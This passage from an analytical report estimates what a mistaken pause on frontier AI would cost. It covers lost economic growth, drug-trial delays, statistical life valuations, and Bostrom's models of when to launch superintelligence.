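| Forecast | Points AI adds to yearly growth | Loss if the boost lasts ten years | Loss if it is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| OECD, low end; Anthropic, modest | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
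| Forecasting panel, median | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| OECD, high end | 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| Panel's economists, rapid AI progress | 1.5 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Panel's experts, rapid AI progress | 2.0 | 0.19 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic, substantial | 3.4 | 0.34 | No limit |
| Anthropic, extreme | 13.4 | 2.3 | No limit |

For the United States, 0.01 of a year's output is about $306 billion. The conversions are rough. They assume each boost starts immediately, although the panel's rapid-scenario figures are for growth around 2050, and they extend Anthropic's 2030 growth rates beyond the period the model covers. They also treat productivity growth as output growth. Output usually rises by more because companies invest more when productivity rises. In Anthropic's modest scenario, productivity ends up 0.7 percent higher and output 1.6 percent higher.

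Estimators who distrust long-range forecasts can stop at 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public version of the scenarios, puts US output that year at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion. If AI's entire contribution were delayed by a year, annualized output at the start of 2030 would be about $0.14 trillion, $1.2 trillion and $5.6 trillion below those levels, respectively.

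However, a pause would delay only part of AI's contribution, because companies would keep adopting existing models. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and that people used it in a tenth of the cases where it could help, so it was used for 1.4 percent of all work. In the substantial scenario, those shares rise to 30 and 40 percent by 2030, and AI is used for 12 percent of work. If the share of tasks AI could affect stayed at 14 percent while adoption rose as forecast, AI would still be used for 5.6 percent. About two-fifths of the increase therefore needs no new capabilities. In the extreme scenario, the same calculation gives about a quarter. The right *d* for a pause on frontier AI is smaller than the *d* for AI as a whole, and adoption alone is likely to explain a larger share of lower forecasts.

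Forecasts also differ because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and better measurements of AI would not resolve that disagreement. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree more about this than about how soon such AI will exist. Two people could therefore agree on which models a pause delayed and still differ tenfold in their estimates of the growth lost.

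Averaging their forecasts before applying the formula underestimates the loss. Suppose AI is equally likely to add 2 percentage points to growth permanently or to add nothing. The average boost is 1 point, for which the formula gives a loss of half a year's output. But the loss is two years' output in one case and zero in the other, so the expected loss is one year's output.

### Explosive growth and its bottlenecks

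One member of the forecasting panel, who writes as Bayesian Investor, expected growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. Forecasts of this kind assume that the supply of workers will stop limiting growth. Companies can build machines but not workers, so in an economy that needs both, long-run growth per person depends on making each worker more productive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models an economy where machines can do every job. Companies can then build their workforce, and output grows about as fast as they add compute and robots. Growiec and Prettner estimate that rate at 20 to 30 percent a year, based on past improvements in computing.

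If the economy grew 30 percent a year instead of 2 percent, *d*, the difference between the two rates, would be 28 percentage points. Delaying this faster growth by one year would cost about 12 years of current output, even if the faster growth lasted only ten years.

Epoch AI's growth model, by Erdil and colleagues (2025), is similar: investment in compute automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more compute. Korinek and colleagues list it as a benchmark for their extreme scenario, in which growth is already far above the rate at which the formula's permanent loss becomes infinite. Growth is faster still in models where AI also automates research, so that more output produces more ideas and more ideas produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. The loss also depends on when the growth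 begins. If the ten-year burst began in 50 years instead of now, and a pause today still delayed it by a year, the loss would fall from 12 years of current output to less than three.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a forum post, argues that if AI will eventually drive nearly all growth, stopping it would be like stopping electricity in 1880, which would have held up most other technologies too. The comparison fits a permanent pause better than a one-year pause. A country that got electricity in 1881 instead of 1880 would have lost some growth but still had most of the gains electricity brought in the twentieth century.

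The main objection to explosive growth is that tasks depend on one another. An architect's drawings are worth little until somebody builds the house, however cheap the drawings become. Korinek and colleagues express this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that cheap tasks are poor substitutes for expensive ones. With that elasticity and no extra capital, if AI did half of all tasks, measured by spending, for free, the cost of producing anything would fall to the square of the remaining half, or a quarter, and output could rise at most fourfold. Over twenty years, that rise would add about 7 points a year to growth. A one-year delay would then lose about two years of current output. The loss is finite because growth returns to normal once the fourfold gain is complete.

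Research also has bottlenecks. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because researchers still need physical experiments. But the model leaves out rapid advances in robotics and some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects a likely lower bound, and several economists who reviewed the work told Anthropic that it may underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

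Robots alone may not make growth explode. The forecasting panel's rapid scenario includes robots that can help in any home or factory, yet economists expected growth of only 3.5 percent. Their reasons for caution about AI and growth in general included slow adoption, ageing populations and shortages of infrastructure. Growiec and Prettner argue that growth can explode only if AI also takes over high-level management, politics and military command, because human decision-makers would otherwise be a bottleneck. An estimator who relies on their model to set *d* at 28 points is therefore assuming that people would have handed over those decisions, and that this would have gone well.

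### Why money totals mislead

After ten years of 30 percent growth, people would be about twenty times richer, and an extra $1,000 would matter much less to them than it does now. A fixed discount rate of 5 percent does not adjust for this. The infinite losses in the table come from adding up future dollars without accounting for their declining value to the people who would receive them.

Economists handle this with a discount rate that rises with growth:

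> *r* = impatience + *γ* × growth in consumption

Here *γ* (gamma) is the curvature of utility, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if *γ* is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if *γ* is 2. In an economy growing at 2 percent, impatience of 3 percent with a *γ* of 1 gives a discount rate of 5 percent, and so does impatience of 1 percent with a *γ* of 2. The two versions give the same results for an economy without AI and differ only in the value of faster growth.

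The next table applies both of these to a one-year delay of a permanent boost. Losses are measured in years of today's output or consumption, valued at what a small extra sum is worth to people now.

| Points AI adds to yearly growth | Fixed 5 percent discount rate | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | No limit | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | No limit | 2.6 | 0.7 |
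| 28 | No limit | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited wealth at once | No limit | No limit | 1.0 |

The choice of *γ* hardly matters for small boosts to growth, where the simple formula is good enough, but it determines the answer for explosive growth. At a *γ* of 2, raising the boost from 8 percentage points to 28 increases the loss by only a quarter, so estimators need not spend much time on whether AI would bring 10 or 30 percent growth.

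The last row relies on a property of utility used in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). When *γ* is above 1, consumption can improve a year of life only up to a limit. The paper starts from US figures of about $40,000 for yearly consumption per person and $250,000 for the value of a year of life, or about six times as much. If a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 points, a year with infinite consumption is worth 7 when *γ* is 2. Each person therefore loses one point, equal in value to a year's consumption, if unlimited wealth is delayed by a year. For 340 million Americans at $40,000 each, that is $13.6 trillion, or about 0.44 of a year's output. With a *γ* of 3, the limit is lower and the loss is half as large.

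The ceiling may not be fixed. No amount of money could buy antibiotics in 1900, and if AI leads to goods that nobody can buy today, the best possible year might score well above 7. Estimates of *γ* are based on choices among existing goods, so they provide little evidence about how far new goods could raise the ceiling.

### Where the result flips

Jones and, separately, Growiec and Prettner modeled how much risk of human extinction faster growth would justify. A mistaken pause involves no such risk, but their results also measure how much welfare the growth adds. If a planner would accept at most a 5 percent chance of losing everything in exchange for faster growth, then that growth supplies 5 percent of the total welfare in the fast-growing future.

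Jones finds that growth of 10 percent instead of 2 percent justifies a one-off extinction risk of up to 35 percent when *γ* is 1.01, but only 4.9 percent when *γ* is 2 and 1.9 percent when it is 3. Replacing 10 percent growth with immediate infinite consumption raises the first figure to 93 percent, but the others only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent. The results change sharply near a *γ* of 1, where utility stops having an upper limit. Jones notes a large exception for AI that also lengthens lives, because extra years of life don't lose their value as people get richer.

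Growiec and Prettner also find that the accepted risk depends heavily on *γ*. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, their planner accepts a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction when *γ* is 1, but only 0.28 percent when it is 1.5, the value they consider realistic. The 0.28 percent figure implies that explosive growth would add almost nothing to human welfare.

Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 percent depends heavily on how they scale consumption, though. They measure it in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their published results are consistent with a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. At a *γ* of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. Redoing the calculation with Jones's value raises the tolerable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. At a *γ* of 2, it rises from about 0.001 percent to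 8 percent. Growth still adds much less welfare above the flip than below it, but with Jones's value, which comes from US evidence, it adds considerably more than Growiec and Prettner's figures imply.

Growiec and Prettner warn that a *γ* estimated from how people spread consumption over time may not describe how humanity should treat extinction. This warning applies less to a mistaken pause, which only delays consumption.

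In a simpler model, Jones finds a second flip, which depends on how dangerous AI is. Society runs an AI that brings 10 percent yearly growth and a fixed yearly risk of extinction, and chooses when to switch it off. At a 1 percent risk and a *γ* of 1, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a *γ* of 2, the best choice is four and a half years. At a 2 percent risk, the AI is never worth switching on for any *γ* of 1 or more, because growth is only five times the risk, while a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

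This simpler model assumes that the economy doesn't grow while the AI is off, which overstates the loss from stopping. Houlden, in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, lets the economy grow at 2 percent without AI. When *γ* is just above 1 and the risk is 1 percent a year, the best running time drops from 37 years to 15, and in another case the AI is no longer worth running at all. An estimate of a pause's cost should likewise count only the 8 percentage points of growth that AI adds, not the full 10 percent.

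Houlden also calculates the effect of a six-month pause in developing an AI that would bring 30 percent growth. He assumes the pause cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Depending on *γ*, the discount rate and the size of the cut, the result ranges from a loss of around 0.4 percent of all future welfare to a gain of 3.27 percent. Every gain comes from the lower risk, so a pause prompted by a false alarm would only reduce welfare.

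All of these models give everyone the same consumption, but the growth that a pause delays might be shared very unevenly. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, income from capital in 2030 is 81 percent higher than it would be without AI, while total income from labour is only 0.5 percent higher. If the owners of that capital are already rich, delaying their gains reduces welfare by less than the estimates in the tables, unless governments would have redistributed the money. Delaying gains to poorer people reduces welfare by more. With a *γ* of 2, someone who lives on half the average US consumption loses twice as much welfare as the average American when unlimited wealth arrives a year late.

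## Medical and scientific advances postponed

Growth figures miss most of the harm from a delayed cure because they include patients' lost output but not their lost years of life. Estimating that loss requires tracing each step between a stronger AI model and a treatment that reaches patients. Researchers choose a biological target, design a drug, test it in cells and animals, run trials in people and apply for approval. A company then has to manufacture the drug, and doctors have to start prescribing it. AI can already take years off the early work, but trials take up most of the time, and AI has hardly shortened them.

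### From a model to a patient

Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs. The company went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, compared with an industry norm of three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that trials in people began in 2021. In September 2026, the company announced that it had dosed the first patient in phase 3, the large final round of trials (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

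AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after phase 3 starts, if all goes well. That would be in 2029 or 2030, eight or nine years after the first trial. AI shortened this drug's development by one and a half to three and a half years, but it will still take about ten years in total.

Much of a trial's length doesn't depend on how fast the drug works. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial treats about 320 patients for one year each, but according to the trial registry, the main results aren't expected until October 2029. Recruiting patients and analysing results take up the other two years. Generate Biomedicines dosed the first phase 3 patient with its AI-optimised asthma antibody in January 2026, and doesn't expect to finish recruiting 1,572 people until the first half of 2028.

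AI could also help by making fewer drugs fail. So far it has done so mainly in phase 1. Among drugs from AI-focused companies, 21 of 24 succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2, according to an analysis that *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI helps chemists make better molecules but does not yet reduce the uncertainty about the biology. An AI-identified drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, for example, never got beyond an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

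Both samples are small. With 4 successes in 10, the true phase 2 success rate could plausibly be between 12 and 74 percent. The phase 1 advantage may also come from easy targets. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI programmes work on established biology, where safety problems are less likely.

Khairil, Benny and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, find that AI cuts the time for early discovery by roughly 30 to 70 percent, while a drug's chance of approval stays at the usual 8 to 12 percent. A higher phase 1 pass rate, if real, would lead to more approved drugs but would not bring any of them to patients sooner. About 70 percent of drugs normally pass phase 1. If AI raised that to 87.5 percent and changed nothing else, a 10 percent chance of approval would become 12.5 percent, and a company with 40 candidates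 would get five approved drugs instead of four.

Regulatory review is short by comparison. By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists identified in 2020 using physics-based simulation and machine learning, and even its discoverers dispute the "AI" label. The FDA has begun a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The review takes about six months of a development process that has lasted almost seven years.

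After approval, factories still have to make the drug and doctors have to choose it. Zasocitinib's closest rival, Sotyktu, was expected to be a blockbuster when it launched in 2022, but it sold only $291 million worldwide in 2025. Psoriasis patients have other treatments, and a cure for a fatal disease with no existing treatment would probably spread faster. In a direct comparison, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14 percent on Sotyktu. If zasocitinib had arrived late, patients could have taken Sotyktu in the meantime, so their loss would have been the difference between the two drugs.

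### The case for fast cures

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that AI will transform the whole process of biological research. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living systems. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent is the main limit. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

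Amodei therefore expects that AI able to do everything a biologist does, including planning and directing experiments, would make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could make a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The results he imagines include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers, as McCarty recounts in *Levers for Biological Progress*.

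Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thinks AI-designed drugs could take about a year each from start to finish, with many in trials at once. He is also optimistic about uptake, since doctors and patients have generally adopted new medicines.

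In the 2024 essay, the five to ten years begin only when such AI exists. In his September 2026 forecast of cures for most major diseases, Amodei counts them from the present, which leaves little time for better models to arrive. On rentosertib's schedule, a drug whose discovery began that month would win approval in about 2036, at the end of the forecast period. The forecast can therefore come true only if trials become much shorter and models improve. Amodei has a personal reason for urgency, because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

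### The case that trials will hold cures back

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo argues that Amodei conflates a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Her test case is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Rat studies predict unusually well how human bones will respond to a drug, so 83.7 percent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. Better AI would create roughly the same situation for other diseases. Yet osteoporosis trials still follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough patients to break a bone. Only two osteoporosis drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

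The example is strong evidence that trials can be slow even when drugs are predictable, but weaker evidence about drugs that work far better than today's. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so researchers could test a drug that prevented twice as many fractures with about a quarter of the patients. But they would still need many patients to find rare side effects, and measuring ten-year survival would still take ten years.

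Slow trials also influence which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a study of cancer research in which blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators usually let blood-cancer trials measure an early marker of benefit, so those trials finish sooner. The same study estimated that bringing a therapy to market one year earlier raises investment by 7 to 23 percent. An estimator should therefore use different trial lengths for different diseases. AI may deliver cancer drugs long before drugs for slow chronic conditions.

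Bostrom expects enormous medical benefits from superintelligence, but he doubts that systems just short of it would cut death rates quickly. Many new treatments would first have to pass extensive trials, and would then need more time to reach enough of the world's patients. He sees this as a reason to keep any pause short, because people could not count on weaker AI to save them during it.

### When trials absorb a delay

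It is tempting to conclude that a pause costs little in medicine because trials are slow anyway. That is true only if trials are what researchers are waiting for. Let *M* be the month in which a sufficiently capable model would have been ready without the pause, and *d* the capability delay. Let *E* be the month in which everything else the next step needs is ready, such as data from an earlier trial. The step begins when both are available, so:

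> Delay to patients = max(*E*, *M* + *d*) − max(*E*, *M*)

The formula leaves out trials that come after the model's contribution. If a model designs a drug six months late, patients get it six months late, whether testing takes one year or ten. A longer trial only moves the loss further into the future, so discounting reduces it somewhat.

A pause has a different effect when a trial must finish before the model can contribute. Suppose no one can design an improved drug without results from a trial that ends in month 18, and a pause delays the model by six months.

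| Model ready without the pause | Model ready with the pause | Delay to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Month 12 | None |
| Month 15 | Month 21 | 3 months |
| Month 20 | Month 26 | 6 months |

When trial sites are scarce, a pause in finding new drug candidates may not delay approvals. Suppose hospitals can start 100 trials a year and 300 good candidates are already waiting. If a year-long pause stopped all new candidates, hospitals would still start 100 trials, and no approval would be late. This holds only if the missing candidates would have been no better than those in the queue. If a stronger model would have designed drugs twice as likely to work, companies would have tested those first, and the pause would deprive patients of the extra drugs that would have succeeded.

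Teslo thinks AI needs far more human data to predict what will work in people, because it learns mostly from cells and animals. If she is right, the pace of discovery itself depends on trials, and a pause that lets trials continue would delay medical progress less. Reform would make trials faster. Australia lets most early trials begin after an ethics committee approves them, without a separate review by the regulator, and industry leaders told Teslo that trial sites there start about twice as fast as in the United States. In a country that adopted such rules, researchers would wait for models more often and for trials less, so a mistaken pause would delay medical progress more. Amodei's one-year trials would have the same effect.

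### Mathematics as a favourable case

In mathematics, almost nothing delays a result except the wait for a capable model. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, followed the next day, and OpenAI published both on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI, Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The Lean community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

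Delaying the latest models by six months would have delayed these proofs by six months if no one could have found them without those models. The formula gives the same answer when *E* is zero.

Mathematicians avoid two of the obstacles Amodei lists for biology, the slowness of living cells and the shortage of clean data. They can also find out within a day whether an answer is right, which lets an AI try many approaches and discard the failures. Biologists rarely have such a quick test, and the only comparable test of a drug is to give it to people and wait. The proofs are good evidence that frontier models can remove the thinking time from a scientific problem, but rentosertib's discovery took 18 months and was already the short part of its history. A proof also has no practical benefit until an engineer builds something that uses it.

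### What a pause leaves running

A halt to frontier training would not stop any of the trials described above. Rentosertib, zasocitinib and the asthma antibody already exist, and their developers need trial participants and regulatory approval, not a stronger model. An estimate that counted these drugs as losses from a pause would therefore be wrong.

Existing models can also help with trials by drafting applications, choosing trial sites, matching patients to trials and managing data, according to Teslo. Recruitment is a large part of the two years that rentosertib's phase 3 takes beyond the treatment itself, so better matching could help considerably. But Teslo doubts that such tools will shorten trials much without regulatory reform. Specialised systems could also continue if the order covers only general-purpose models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of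 proteins, had produced more than 214 million predictions by 2024. According to Khairil and colleagues, it is still weak at predicting how proteins move and how drugs bind to them.

A pause would postpone AI that can do a biologist's whole job, and perhaps AI that picks better drug targets. Better targets would be valuable because drugs so often fail in phase 2 trials, but it isn't clear that a stronger model would be enough to find them. If the main obstacle is a lack of human data, existing models with more data might do as well.

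The losses would also come late. A model due in January 2027 might lead to a drug candidate in mid-2028 and, after eight or nine years of trials, to an approved drug in about 2037. With Amodei's one-year trials, the drug would arrive in 2029. An estimate covering only the five years after a pause would include no loss from that drug on the slower schedule, even though later patients would bear the full delay.

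### Pricing later health

US agencies usually put a dollar value on deaths using the value of a statistical life. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the health department's central figure as $14.1 million in 2025 dollars. *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (Congressional Research Service) explains that White House guidance from 2003 advised agencies not to vary this value by age, but to consider reporting a second estimate based on years of life. The second estimate matters for AI-driven medicine because many of the diseases it might cure kill mainly old people.

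The value of an extra year of life also depends on a person's age and health. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) models what Americans would pay for longer and healthier lives. An 80-year-old would pay about $288,000 for an extra year of life expectancy if health kept declining at the usual rate, but $380,000 if the year came from slower ageing, which also improves health. A 20-year-old would pay less for the same gains, $142,000 and $263,000 respectively, because the benefits are decades away and some people will not live to enjoy them.

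Scott and colleagues value one extra year of US life expectancy from slower ageing at $37.6 trillion across all ages. Of this, $29.7 trillion goes to people alive in 2017, the model's starting year, and the rest to people not yet born. The total is the value of having the treatment rather than never having it. If the treatment arrives a year late, the loss at a 3 percent discount rate is about 2.9 percent of the total, or roughly $1.1 trillion. Using the full $37.6 trillion as the cost of a year's delay would overstate that cost by a factor of about 34.

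*Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* seems to make the same mistake when it compares the $38 trillion with an older estimate of $7.1 trillion over 50 years for a different slowdown in ageing. It describes the difference as 270-fold, which is the ratio if the $38 trillion recurs every year for 50 years. As a single total, the $38 trillion is about five times the older figure, before adjusting for inflation or for the different treatments.

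Scott and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of the cost of delaying Amodei's scenario. Clancy's estimate of the value of faster progress, described in the previous section, implies that ordinary medical progress adds about 0.1 years to US life expectancy each year. At ten times that pace, life expectancy would rise by ten years in a decade. Scott and colleagues value a ten-year gain from slower ageing at $366.8 trillion, so delaying it by a year would cost about $10.7 trillion, or somewhat less because the gain would build up gradually. That is about a third of a year's US output. The estimate covers slower ageing, not an end to ageing, and it overlaps with any growth figure that already includes longer lives.

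### One treatment, six months late

If a pause caused a six-month delay to a treatment that would prevent 500,000 deaths a year, the delay would lead to 250,000 more deaths. This holds however slow the uptake, as long as the whole schedule moves back by six months.

The number of life years depends on who the patients are. The table values each death at Kearsley's $14.1 million and, alternatively, each life year at $282,000, the low official value that Clancy used. It applies no discounting.

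| Years each patient would have gained | Life years lost | Loss at $14.1 million per death | Loss at $282,000 per life year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 million | $3.5 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 25 | 6.25 million | $3.5 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 50 | 12.5 million | $3.5 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| 65 | 16.25 million | $3.5 trillion | $4.6 trillion |

Valuing each death at $14.1 million gives the same loss as valuing each lost life year at $282,000 if each patient would have gained 50 years. The price per death gives a loss five times as large for diseases of old age, such as most cancers or dementia, while the price per life year gives the larger loss for diseases that kill small children. Reporting only one of the two estimates therefore implies a judgment about how much a patient's age should count.

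If the treatment would have arrived ten years from now, discounting at 3 percent lowers the $3.5 trillion to $2.6 trillion and the $0.7 trillion to about $0.5 trillion. The chance of success makes a bigger difference, because the table's figures are for a treatment that works, and only about one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval. For a single candidate with those odds, the expected loss is 25,000 lives, worth $350 billion or, if each patient would have gained ten years, $70 billion. A forecast that AI will cure a disease already includes the success of some candidate, so the loss should be multiplied by the probability that the forecast is correct instead of by one candidate's odds.

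Both prices reflect what Americans would pay. If most of the patients live in poorer countries, prices based on their own incomes would be much lower. The number of deaths would be the same, which is a good reason to report it next to any dollar total.

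## Deaths during the delay, counted for people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom bases his case against long delays on this death toll. The treatment in the previous example would prevent 500,000 deaths a year, fewer than one in a hundred of the total. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths, each month of delay would result in about five million more deaths.

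About 680 million people, or about 8 percent of everyone now alive, would die during a ten-year delay. This total assumes an average of 68 million deaths a year, with forecasts putting yearly deaths at around 74 million by 2035. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum post in favour of faster AI development, puts the toll of a ten-year delay at nearly a billion, which would require almost 100 million deaths a year, well above the forecast.

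### What the count assumes

All of these totals are right only if AI would have prevented nearly every death, and soon. That would require an end to ageing, because an 85-year-old who is cured of cancer will usually die of something else within a few years. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6.2 million deaths.

The assumption is easier to defend if a takeoff was under way and would have gone well. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* points out that the usual extinction scenarios involve AI with extraordinary abilities, such as building molecular-scale machines, and that such AI could also cure ageing. If no takeoff was under way, the estimate should not start from 62 million.

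The date when the cures would have arrived without a pause affects who dies during the delay more than how many die. Anyone who dies before that date would have died without the pause too. If slow trials would have held the cures back until 2050, the pause makes little difference to most people now over 70. By then, other medicine may also have saved some of the remaining patients.

A reply under the same post gives a reason to expect a long wait, although its writer wants AI to move faster. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also depended on industries that did not exist yet, such as large plants for liquefying helium. The writer expects that better medical AI will likewise not be enough to reverse ageing, which will take AI that can do most kinds of work. If so, a pause on general-purpose models would delay the cures, but so would the time needed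 to build the industries they depend on.

If the cures depend on the AI at the end of takeoff, a 12-month halt delays them by only 5.2 months in Gan's scenario, and about 27 million people die during the delay instead of 62 million. The toll could also be higher than estimated, because the daily count excludes deaths from any future war or engineered pandemic that better AI would have helped to prevent.

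### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who will die without it. In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person would live 40 more years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average.

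Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if:

> (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97 percent

The general version uses the yearly risk of death before and after launch, *m*₀ and *m*₁, and the quality of life before and after, *q*₀ and *q*₁:

> *x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life after launch is ten times as good, the limit rises to 99.7 percent. If AI adds only 20 years, so people live another 60 years on average, the limit falls to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life is also twice as good.

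In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader objected that the same formula would justify killing 97 percent of people for certain to give 1,400 years of life to each of the other 3 percent. Bostrom replied that the formula shows when life expectancy rises, not whether a risk is acceptable. He added that he had chosen the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration.

### How long to wait when the danger is real

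Bostrom's fuller models ask when to launch. Waiting lowers the risk because safety research continues, but people go on dying in the meantime. If the risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the average person's remaining years with a launch at time *t* are:

> *E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p* × e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people still alive by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch date maximizes *E*.

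The table gives the best delays that Bostrom finds when safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row after the first adds one consideration to the row above it.

| What the model counts | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3 percent | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
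| Life after launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year worth less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

With a starting risk of 5 percent or less, the best delay in every row is none.

In the model, the best delay is shorter when safety research is either very fast or very slow. At a starting risk of 50 percent, it falls from the first row's 9.4 years to 1.7 if research removes 90 percent of the risk each year, because the work is soon done. If research removes only 1 percent a year, the best delay is zero, because the deaths during a wait would outweigh the small gain in safety.

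Discounting lengthens the optimal delay, because most of the benefits of a successful launch are centuries away, while the risk of dying in the launch is immediate. A better quality of life after launch shortens the delay, but only up to a point. With a 3 percent discount rate and a tenth of the risk removed each year, some delay is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 34 percent, however good life afterwards would be.

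The quality of life after launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. At a starting risk of 50 percent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life then is no better than now. If it is twice as good, the same increase shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because more impatient people are less willing to wait for the better life.

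In the last row, ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would otherwise have 1,390. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from studies of how people value length of life. At his middle setting, and before discounting, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. People then have less to gain from a gamble, so they wait longer.

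The acceptable risks are much smaller in an earlier model of the same kind. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. AGI here means AI with general abilities like a person's. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks, which fits Bostrom's results for people now alive.

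### The loss when the alarm was false

In a mistaken pause, the operation would have been safe all along and the patient waited for nothing. Bostrom does not price that case, but his equation can. Setting the risk *p* to zero makes the best delay zero in every version of the model, and the cost of any other delay is the drop in *E*. To a close approximation:

> Loss per person = (share who die during the delay − share who would have died anyway) × life expectancy afterwards

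With a yearly death risk of 1 in 40, about 2.47 percent of people die during a one-year delay. About 0.07 percent would have died if AI had already cut the risk to 1 in 1,400. The difference is 2.4 percent, and each of those people loses 1,400 years on average, so the loss is about 34 years per person now alive. If life expectancy after launch is only 60 years, the same calculation gives about half a year, so the assumption about ageing alone changes the loss nearly seventyfold.

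The figure of 34 years is too high because the model greatly overstates deaths. An annual risk of 1 in 40 across 8.3 billion people means about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual 62 million. A constant risk of 1 in 40 does give people 40 more years on average, but real deaths are concentrated in old age and much of the world's population is young, so many more people survive the next few years than the model implies.

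About 0.75 percent of people die each year. Subtracting the 0.07 percent who would have died anyway and multiplying by 1,400 gives a loss of about 9.5 years per person.

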